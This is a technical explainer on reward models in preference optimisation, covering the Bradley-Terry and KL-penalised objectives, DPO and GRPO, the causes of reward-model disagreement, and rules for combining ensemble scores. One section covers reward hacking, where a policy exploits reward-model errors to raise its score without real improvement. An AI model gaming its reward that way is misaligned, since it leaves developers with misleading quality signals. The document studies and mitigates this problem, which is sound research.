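# Reward-model disagreement and aggregation in preference optimisation: when consensus helps and when it suppresses useful variation

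## How reward models steer a generative model

A reward model gives an output a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. Companies that build chatbots and image generators use these scores late in training, once the generator can produce fluent text or plausible pictures. The scores stand in for human judgments because a training run produces far more outputs than people could review. Researchers call the generator being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Preference optimisation is any training that moves the policy towards preferred outputs.

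Developers often have several reward models for the same job, and the models' scores often conflict. Developers must then average the scores, take a vote, or keep the scores separate. Some conflicts are errors that a good average removes, but others reflect real differences in what people want, and averaging removes those too. How much this matters depends on how a score changes what the policy produces.

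### From preference pairs to scores

Annotators usually pick the better of two outputs for a prompt rather than scoring each one, because people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Annotators still disagree on these comparisons. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put the usual rate of agreement between annotators at 60 to 75 per cent.

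The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and outputs y₁ and y₂ with rewards r, it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Only the gap between the two rewards counts. A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that 73 per cent of choices should go to the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 3 means 95 per cent. To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it to minimise the average of

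−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over all the pairs, where y⁺ is the output the annotator chose and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected. A pair in the right order with a gap of 3 costs about 0.05. The same gap in the wrong order costs about 3.05, so confident mistakes dominate the loss.

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt, so it does not change if we add 10 to every score for one prompt and subtract 4 from every score for another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a shift, C(x), changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the training objective described below. The shift is therefore harmless when there is only one reward model.

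Arbitrary offsets in reward models' scores can do real damage when a developer combines two models. Suppose the first gives a pair of answers 5 and 4, while the second gives them −3 and −1. A cautious developer who takes the lower score for each answer gets −3 and −1, so the first reward model has no influence, purely because of an arbitrary offset. Averaging avoids this problem because the offsets add the same amount to every answer to the prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, warned that the minimum and the median become meaningless across reward models for this reason. They added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every reward model's scores towards a common centre at zero. Reward models that learn from labels on single outputs, such as toxicity ratings, do not have this problem.

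### The KL-penalised objective

Once the reward model exists, the standard objective for the policy π is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, which is the model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy drifts. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate. Rafailov and colleagues add that it preserves variety and prevents mode collapse, in which outputs concentrate on one or a few types.

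This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. In words, each output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The per-prompt constant multiplies every output by the same factor, so it vanishes into Z(x).

The weight β sets how strongly the reward changes the model's outputs, with a smaller β giving a stronger effect. At the optimum, if output A scores 1 point above output B, the odds of A over B rise 2.7-fold at β = 1 and about 22,000-fold at β = 0.1. Two outputs with equal rewards keep their old odds at any β, but when β is small, even a slight difference in reward can change the odds greatly. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports β = 0.01 for a text-to-image generator and 0.02 for image editing. At 0.01, a reward gap of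 a tenth of a point is enough for the same 22,000-fold change. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, and the scale of the rewards varies between studies, so β values from different papers are hard to compare directly. Notation also differs between papers. Halpern and colleagues, for instance, write β for the inverse of this weight, so a larger value means stronger optimisation.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) stresses that this holds even for a reward that captures human preferences perfectly, so a loss of variety does not prove that the reward model was wrong.

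### Best-of-n, DPO and GRPO

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The developer samples n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.4 for n = 12,500, the largest value that Coste and colleagues tried. This bound grows slowly with n, but the compute required grows in proportion to n.

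Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy itself,

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))),

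which raises the probability of chosen outputs relative to rejected ones. Any conflict in the preference pairs passes straight into the policy, with no score in between that a developer could inspect or combine.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and belongs to reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates outputs, receives rewards and shifts accordingly. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and gives each one an advantage:

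advantage of output i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the mean removes any constant shared by all of a prompt's rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation also removes their scale. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 yield the same advantages as rewards of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0, so a trivial difference in reward can affect training as much as a large one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting bias towards prompts whose outputs barely vary in correctness, and a proposal to drop the division. Without the division, however, questions with many failures and a rare success count for less.

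Developers also chain these methods. The open Olmo 3 language models went through DPO and then a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty at all, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

### Reward hacking and the "gold" reward model

A policy optimised against a reward model will find outputs that exploit the model's errors, raising the reward score without improving real quality. This is called reward hacking, or overoptimisation. Measuring it with human judges is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.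 They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores, which they shifted afterwards so that the starting policy averaged zero on each reward model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. With larger proxies and more data, the gold score began to fall later. In these runs, a KL penalty gave no benefit beyond that of early stopping, though this result might depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods follow the same curve, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

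If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking the highest proxy score would partly reward luck. The gold score would then lag behind the proxy, but Gao and colleagues showed that it would never fall. Since it did fall, either the noise has a different distribution or the proxies are wrong in some more systematic way. Averaging several reward models works well against independent noise but much less well against errors the models share.

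Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They derived a ceiling on the gain in gold reward that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Beyond a certain KL divergence, further optimisation brings no gain without more preference data. Even a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. Their measurements tested the dependence on M and fit the formula closely. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost equally well, so the evidence that gains grow slowly with data is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

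The gold set-up contains a single judge, so when two proxies rank a pair of outputs differently, at least one of them must be wrong. Coste and colleagues made the set-up more realistic by flipping a quarter of the labels, but a flipped label is still an error about that judge's preferences. Experiments of this kind can test how well a combination of reward models removes error, but not how it affects two groups of people who want different things.

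### Measuring diversity

Diversity is how much a policy's outputs differ, either within one prompt or across prompts. A policy can be diverse across prompts but not within them, for example if it answers each question differently and gives the same answer every time to any one question.

When the options are countable, the natural measure of variation is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Its exponential is easier to interpret, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes it as the effective number of equally likely options. Three equally likely answers give 3, while three answers with probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 per cent give about 1.1.

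Researchers compare samples of whole essays or images, which can't be counted in this way. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. One measure is the average distance between embeddings. Another, the Vendi score, converts the similarities between outputs into an effective number of different outputs, from 1 if all 16 are identical to 16 if they have nothing in common. A third, coverage, is the number of items from a set of styles or answers that appear at least once. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts the different final answers among k attempts at a mathematics question.

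These measures can contradict one another. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that variety of wording in one Olmo 3 line rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after training, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, meaning the stories became more similar. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the system with the highest word-level entropy in a benchmark produced samples that overlapped completely. The paper also points out that a scorer that rates one output at a time cannot detect that all the outputs are alike, a limitation that applies to ordinary reward models too.

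A fall in diversity may be welcome if the lost outputs were wrong. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured the distance among all outputs and again among only the correct ones, which separates the removal of errors from a loss of variety among correct answers.

### One prompt, two reward models

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten openly available reward models to score every word and word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model, built on Google's Gemma, gave its top score to "LOVE", while another, built on Meta's Llama, gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) notes that these answers differed even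 though the same developer had trained both models on the same preference data.

A simplified version with invented scores and a third answer shows what is at stake.

| Output | Reward model A | Reward model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Hope | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Freedom | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to the three answers and β is 0.1. The optimal policy for the average score answers "Hope" almost 99 per cent of the time, though neither reward model ranks it first. If the developer instead trains one policy on each reward model and samples from them equally often, "Love" and "Freedom" each appear about half the time, and "Hope" appears less than 1 per cent of the time.

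"Hope" may be the safe choice if A and B each overrate a favourite because of some accident in the underlying language model. It may also be a bland compromise between people who care about different things and would each have preferred a straight answer. The table would look the same in both cases, so it can't settle what the training signal should be.

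## Why reward models disagree

Reward models can give conflicting scores because of random variation in training, because they started from different language models, because they measure different qualities, or because the people who supplied the preferences disagreed. Averaging the scores works much better for some of these causes than for others.

### Chance in training

A reward model learns from a limited set of preference pairs, and many scoring functions fit those pairs about equally well. These functions can diverge on outputs unlike those in the data, a problem known as underspecification. Eisenstein and colleagues measured it with reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The seed determined each model's starting weights and which part of a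 large text collection it saw. For each task, they then turned each language model into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing summaries that stay faithful to their source.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets. The largest ones averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2 per cent on dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

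The differences appeared when each model picked the best of 16 new outputs. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same one. If they picked at random, they would agree about 6 per cent of the time.

| Task and model size | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 45% | 70% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 39% | 65% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 40% | 57% |
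| Dialogue, 220 million | 41% | 62% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 41% | 58% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 44% | 55% |

Models from different pretraining seeds picked different outputs more than half the time in every row, and making the models larger did not reduce the disagreement. Some of these conflicts are harmless, because several of the 16 outputs may be about equally good, but the scores suggest that others matter. When one of the largest Reddit models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own score for the pick was 2.2 points above its average for a single summary. The gain was about 2.0 points when scored by models that shared its pretraining seed, and 1.7 when scored by models from other seeds, about a quarter less than by its own scoring. Reward models that share a pretrained model also share some of its errors, which is why ensembles drawn from several pretraining runs tend to work better.

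Disagreement also grows as the policy trains. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at regular intervals during reinforcement learning and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, most of all when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower throughout for models with different pretraining seeds. Training pushes the policy towards outputs that the preference data barely cover, so the data do less to make the reward models agree on them.

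More recent base models show the same instability. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from Gemma 2B on the same data with the same settings. The ten models gave widely varying scores to a correct answer about who created Superman, a factual question with little room for taste. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the spread to small preference datasets and the randomness of short training runs. Part of it could also come from arbitrary per-prompt offsets. These cannot affect the best-of-16 comparison, so that comparison is stronger evidence.

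### Values inherited from the base model

Switching to another company's language model is a bigger change than changing the seed. Christian and colleagues tested whether the split between "Love" and "Freedom" described earlier was part of a pattern. They used the same ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, all ranked highly on a public benchmark. The models scored words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. The words came from a list psychologists had compiled to capture agency, meaning individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "family").

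The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the "worst thing" prompts, as expected if the scores reflect an evaluation rather than familiarity with certain words. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is usually considered moderate. Communion words still outnumbered agency words among the ten top-scoring words in both families. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

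A second word list, covering moral concepts, gave less clear results. With positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher as answers to both "best" and "worst", which is hard to interpret as a value.

Published reward models based on Gemma and Llama may disagree for reasons other than their base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, and their developers had used various datasets and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings. When they used about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed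 over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data shrank the gap, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs.

That figure is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma one, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the others. Two published reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too.

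The leanings are already there before any preference training. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the two base models assign to the words, both in the chat versions and in the versions that had only been pretrained. They also treated the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities as a reward, as DPO does. The raw ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever use, so they weighted it by the average probability:

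score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is a word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. In a comparison of the two small models across about 85,500 words and word fragments, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

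Researchers can score an entire vocabulary when answers are limited to one word, but people usually ask chatbots for much longer answers. In its 2025 work, the group found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. How strongly these leanings affect a full essay or conversation is still uncertain.

### Scorers that measure different qualities

The reward models discussed so far were all meant to predict overall preference. Developers also use scorers for particular qualities, and an output can score well on one and badly on another. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how common this is in Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of image pairs in which people chose the picture they preferred. The paper applied three automatic scores to 511,840 pairs with a clear winner. The Aesthetic Score estimates visual appeal, while CLIP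 Score and VQAScore estimate how well the picture matches the prompt.

Only 101,573 of the winners, or 20 per cent, scored at least as high as the loser on all three measures. Nearly half scored lower on aesthetics, and about 40 per cent scored lower on each measure of prompt matching. More than 70 per cent scored lower on the Aesthetic Score, the CLIP Score or both.

If about half the winners pass the aesthetic test and 60 per cent pass each of the other two, three unrelated tests would let through about 18 per cent (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6). The observed 20 per cent is close to that, so these counts do not show a strong conflict between beauty and accuracy. So few winners pass all three mainly because each score alone is a weak predictor of what people chose, and the aesthetic score is barely better than chance. The count also depends on how strict the test is. Allowing the winner to trail by up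 to one point on the aesthetic scale nearly doubles it, to 201,885.

Some conflicts between reward models are surely real trade-offs. A person who asks for a red bicycle may choose a plain picture of one over a beautiful picture of a blue one, and the aesthetic score and the matching score can rank those two pictures differently and both be right. When CLIP Score and VQAScore conflict, one of them is more likely to be wrong, because both are meant to measure how well an image matches its prompt. Removing every pair on which the scores conflict would discard the trade-offs along with the errors.

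Language models that act as judges also have different strengths. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists results from a benchmark that tests helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Of two 2024 models picking the best of several answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher for helpfulness (70.5 against 63.9) and GPT-4o scored higher for harmlessness (68.2 against 51.8). A combined score would have hidden this difference.

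### Disagreement among people

Most preference datasets give one label per pair, which hides any disagreement among the annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments for two such datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of both answers in about 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if annotators favoured opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were divided.

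They then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, often assigning several to one pair. Length was the most common, in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample. One annotator might like a 356-word answer about gold and silver necklaces, while another prefers the 53-word version. Formatting played a part in 20 and 32 per cent, ambiguous prompts in 20 and 22 per cent, and errors in the answers, which some annotators may miss or judge less harshly, in 14 and 24 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste and similar factors influenced more than 75 per cent of the disagreements. The researchers assigned these causes from their own reading of the pairs, and they agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

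Wang and colleagues examined how ratings were distributed in the same datasets. Ratings would usually form one cluster if people made random errors in reporting the same value, but several if people belonged to different camps. In HelpSteer2, where they coded ratings from 0 to 4, the helpfulness ratings for 43 per cent of answers spanned at least two points. The ratings formed separate clusters for 28 per cent of answers and included both low and high values for 24 per cent. Correctness ratings were almost as divided. In MultiPref, annotators preferred different responses in 46 per cent of pairs. This figure is higher than Zhang and colleagues' because it includes slight preferences.

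Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that human preferences often have several peaks. But with only three to five ratings per answer, gaps also appear by chance. Suppose three people independently rate an answer 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 in 16, a distribution with a single peak at 2. Their highest and lowest ratings will differ by at least two points 53 per cent of the time, and 32 per cent of the time they will leave an unused rating between two used ones. The HelpSteer2 percentages are therefore compatible with wide, single-peaked noise, at least if ratings separated by such a gap count as separate clusters.

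Other evidence makes pure noise less plausible. Annotators agreed completely on harmlessness in 87 per cent of MultiPref examples, so they were not answering at random, although they may have agreed because most of the responses were harmless. Zhang and colleagues also identified causes of disagreement, such as length and formatting, on which people could well have lasting tastes. The best test would be whether the same people agree with each other across many prompts.

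### Reward models that output a distribution

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the annotators love and half hate. Some researchers have built reward models that predict a range of scores instead. The simplest version predicts a mean and a standard deviation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares such models with ordinary ones, using datasets with several annotations per pair so that training can use the share of annotators who preferred each answer instead of a single winner. However, a mean and a standard deviation describe a bell curve, which has only one peak and so cannot show that annotators split into two opposed groups.

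Wang and colleagues designed a reward model to represent reward distributions with several peaks. A fixed 8-billion-parameter language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Guided by those numbers, a much smaller network refines random noise into a reward over ten steps, much as an image generator refines noise into a picture. Repeating the refinement 32 times from different noise gives 32 rewards for the same answer. Developers can average them, measure their spread or look for separate groups. Scoring an answer takes about 1.6 times as long as with an ordinary reward model that uses the same language model.

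The researchers compared these samples with the HelpSteer2 ratings by measuring how far the predicted ratings would have to shift along the scale to match the human ones. For helpfulness, the average distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall mix of ratings for every answer. For correctness, it was 0.85 compared with 1.02, but the baseline did slightly better on two other measures.

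The predictions also had several peaks more often when people disagreed. This happened for 38 per cent of answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 56 per cent of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63 per cent of those with both low and high ratings. The model saw only the text, so something in the text must make disagreement more likely. The signal is rough, though, since more than a third of the predictions had several peaks even where people nearly agreed. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict distributions, and these distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones better than standard models did, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

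### Separating error from real variation

Differences between seeds are the clearest case of error. A random seed contains no information about what anyone wants, so if two seeds rank a pair differently, the data did not determine the ranking. Differences between base models are also accidental from the annotators' point of view, but they are harder to recognise because they look like differences in human values. If a developer takes a vote among three Llama-based reward models and one Gemma-based one, the choice of models gives agency an advantage, whatever the annotators wanted.

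Scorers that measure different qualities can disagree even if all of them are accurate. Disagreements between people can also reflect real differences in preference, but some human ratings hardly reflect a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which one person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. In 57 per cent of these cases, they judged that the person had no real preference. In another 32 per cent, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One annotator gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and then 54, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because the sample included only inconsistent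 ratings, the percentages do not show how common such ratings are overall.

Averaging ratings may not cancel the noise from inconsistent annotators. In a dataset of harm ratings analysed by Ghafouri and colleagues, the more consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. They did not test whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

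Researchers also distinguish error from disagreement in different ways. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors. It treats annotators as disagreeing when they agree on the order of the answers but rate their quality differently, for example when one rates the worse answer "normal" and another rates it "bad". This definition does not cover people who sincerely prefer opposite answers, as many did in MultiPref. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when people disagree for valid reasons, how developers combine their judgments determines which interpretations the model can learn from.

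Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score divided pairs almost as decisively as agreed ones, so the scores give little help in telling them apart. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, gave an average score gap of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Majority labels make this likely, because a 3–1 split and a 4–0 split produce the same label. Training on every individual judgment did not solve the problem. Even a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model would be ambiguous, since equal scores could mean two equal and opposing camps or people with no preference.

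Reward models can agree on a question that divides people, or disagree about an answer that nearly everyone would accept. To find out why they disagree, developers need to change one thing at a time, such as retraining with a new seed or swapping the base model while keeping the data fixed. They can also have the same person rate the same answers twice, and record who gave each rating to reveal lasting differences between people.

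Even these checks can miss differences in what people think they are rating. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could rate consistently and still disagree with the other on every pair. Clearer instructions might remove that disagreement, but they would not resolve one between two people who understand the question the same way and want different answers.

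## Rules for combining an ensemble's scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, such as predicting which summary people would prefer. *RewardUQ* (2026) reports that ensembles are the most common way to estimate how uncertain a reward is. Developers usually build one by repeating the training with different random seeds, and sometimes also resample the preference data for each model. An aggregation rule combines the models' scores for an output into a single reward. The choice of rule matters most for outputs the models disagree on.

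### Five aggregation rules

Suppose k reward models score an output. Let r̄ be the mean of their scores and s the standard deviation, so that s² is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The common rules are:

- **Mean:** r̄
- **Median:** the middle score
- **Minimum**, also called worst-case optimisation: the lowest score
- **Mean minus standard deviation:** r̄ − c·s
- **Variance-penalised reward**, also called uncertainty-weighted optimisation: r̄ − λ·s²

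The developer sets c and λ, and larger values mean more caution.

Averaging reduces random error, but one reward model that badly overrates an output still pulls the mean up, so the policy can exploit the error, as Coste and colleagues point out. The median ignores how extreme an outlying score is. Taking the minimum gives a bad output a low reward as long as at least one model scores it correctly, but one mistaken low score can also give a good output a low reward.

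The two penalised rules fall between the mean and the minimum when c and λ are moderate. The standard deviation has the same units as the reward, so a given c has the same relative effect at any reward scale. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so a developer who rescales the rewards must also reset λ. Like the minimum and the median, both penalised rules need reward models with comparable zero points, because arbitrary per-prompt offsets also distort the spread of the scores.

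In the following example with invented scores, the rules choose different outputs. The penalised rules use c = 1 and λ = 0.5.

| | Output A | Output B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 4 | 2.5 | A |
| Reward model 2 | 4 | 2 | A |
| Reward model 3 | 1 | 3 | B |
| Mean | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| Median | 4 | 2.5 | A |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 2.09 | B |
| Variance-penalised | 2.00 | 2.42 | B |

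Two models give A a high score and one gives it a low score, while all three give B a moderate score. If A's scores were 7, 1 and 1 instead, its mean would still be 3, above B's, but its median would drop to 1, below B's. With the variance penalty, B ranks above A once λ exceeds about 0.27.

These choices have large effects in training. If A and B start out equally likely and the KL weight β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces A about 150 times as often as B under the mean, but B about 22,000 times as often as A under the minimum.

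### What each rule assumes

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive three of these rules from one formula. Imagine an opponent who can change how much weight each reward model gets, in order to make an output's average score as low as possible. The opponent pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights. The lowest total the opponent can reach is

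reward = −β log( (1/k) Σ exp(−rᵢ / β) ).

If β is very large, the penalty keeps the opponent from changing the weights, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces exactly to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Here β controls caution about the reward, and Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the KL weight on the policy only for simplicity.

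In the example above, β = 1 gives A a reward of 2.00 and B a reward of 2.42, the same as the variance-penalised values in the table. With β = 0.1, the formula gives 1.11 and 2.11, close to their lowest scores. But the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) = 5 gives A a reward of −7, which no reweighting of the three models could produce, because A's lowest score is 1.

Hahami and colleagues note this excess of caution at small β but still recommend the variance form as a default for small ensembles, because the finer shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71 per cent with five models. The recommended λ is also far from what has worked in practice. In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 with a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula gives 50. The formula is therefore more useful for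 showing the assumptions behind each rule than for choosing λ.

### Conservative rules and label noise

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in the "gold" set-up described earlier, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Most experiments used ensembles of five reward models with 44 million parameters each. All five came from the same pretrained model and trained on the same labels, so they differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data.

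In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 outputs per prompt, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average single reward model. The final gold score was about 30 per cent higher with clean labels and up to 75 per cent higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. None of the rules led to overoptimisation with clean labels, but with noisy labels the gold score eventually began to fall under the mean, though not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

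Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

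Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement within the ensemble during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean, but by only about 20 per cent with the variance penalty. They take this as a sign that the mean lets the policy exploit individual models' errors. This is weaker evidence than the gold scores, however, because the variance penalty directly rewards the policy for keeping the variance low.

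The gains also appeared with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, and both were noticeably better than ensembles of three.

### Different pretraining or different fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to compare two kinds of five-model ensemble. The reward models in a pretraining ensemble have different pretraining seeds, while those in a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretraining seed and differ only in their later training. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the ensemble's pick above an output from the starting policy.

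The table shows win rates for reward models with 3 billion parameters, which picked the best of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies.

| Rule | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, different fine-tuning | Dialogue, different pretraining | Dialogue, different fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
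| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

Every ensemble beat the single reward models, which averaged 85.3 per cent on summaries and 77.9 per cent on dialogue. The mean was the best rule in all four columns. On summaries, how the ensemble's models differed mattered more than the rule, since even the worst rule with different pretraining beat the best rule with different fine-tuning. On dialogue, the rule mattered at least as much.

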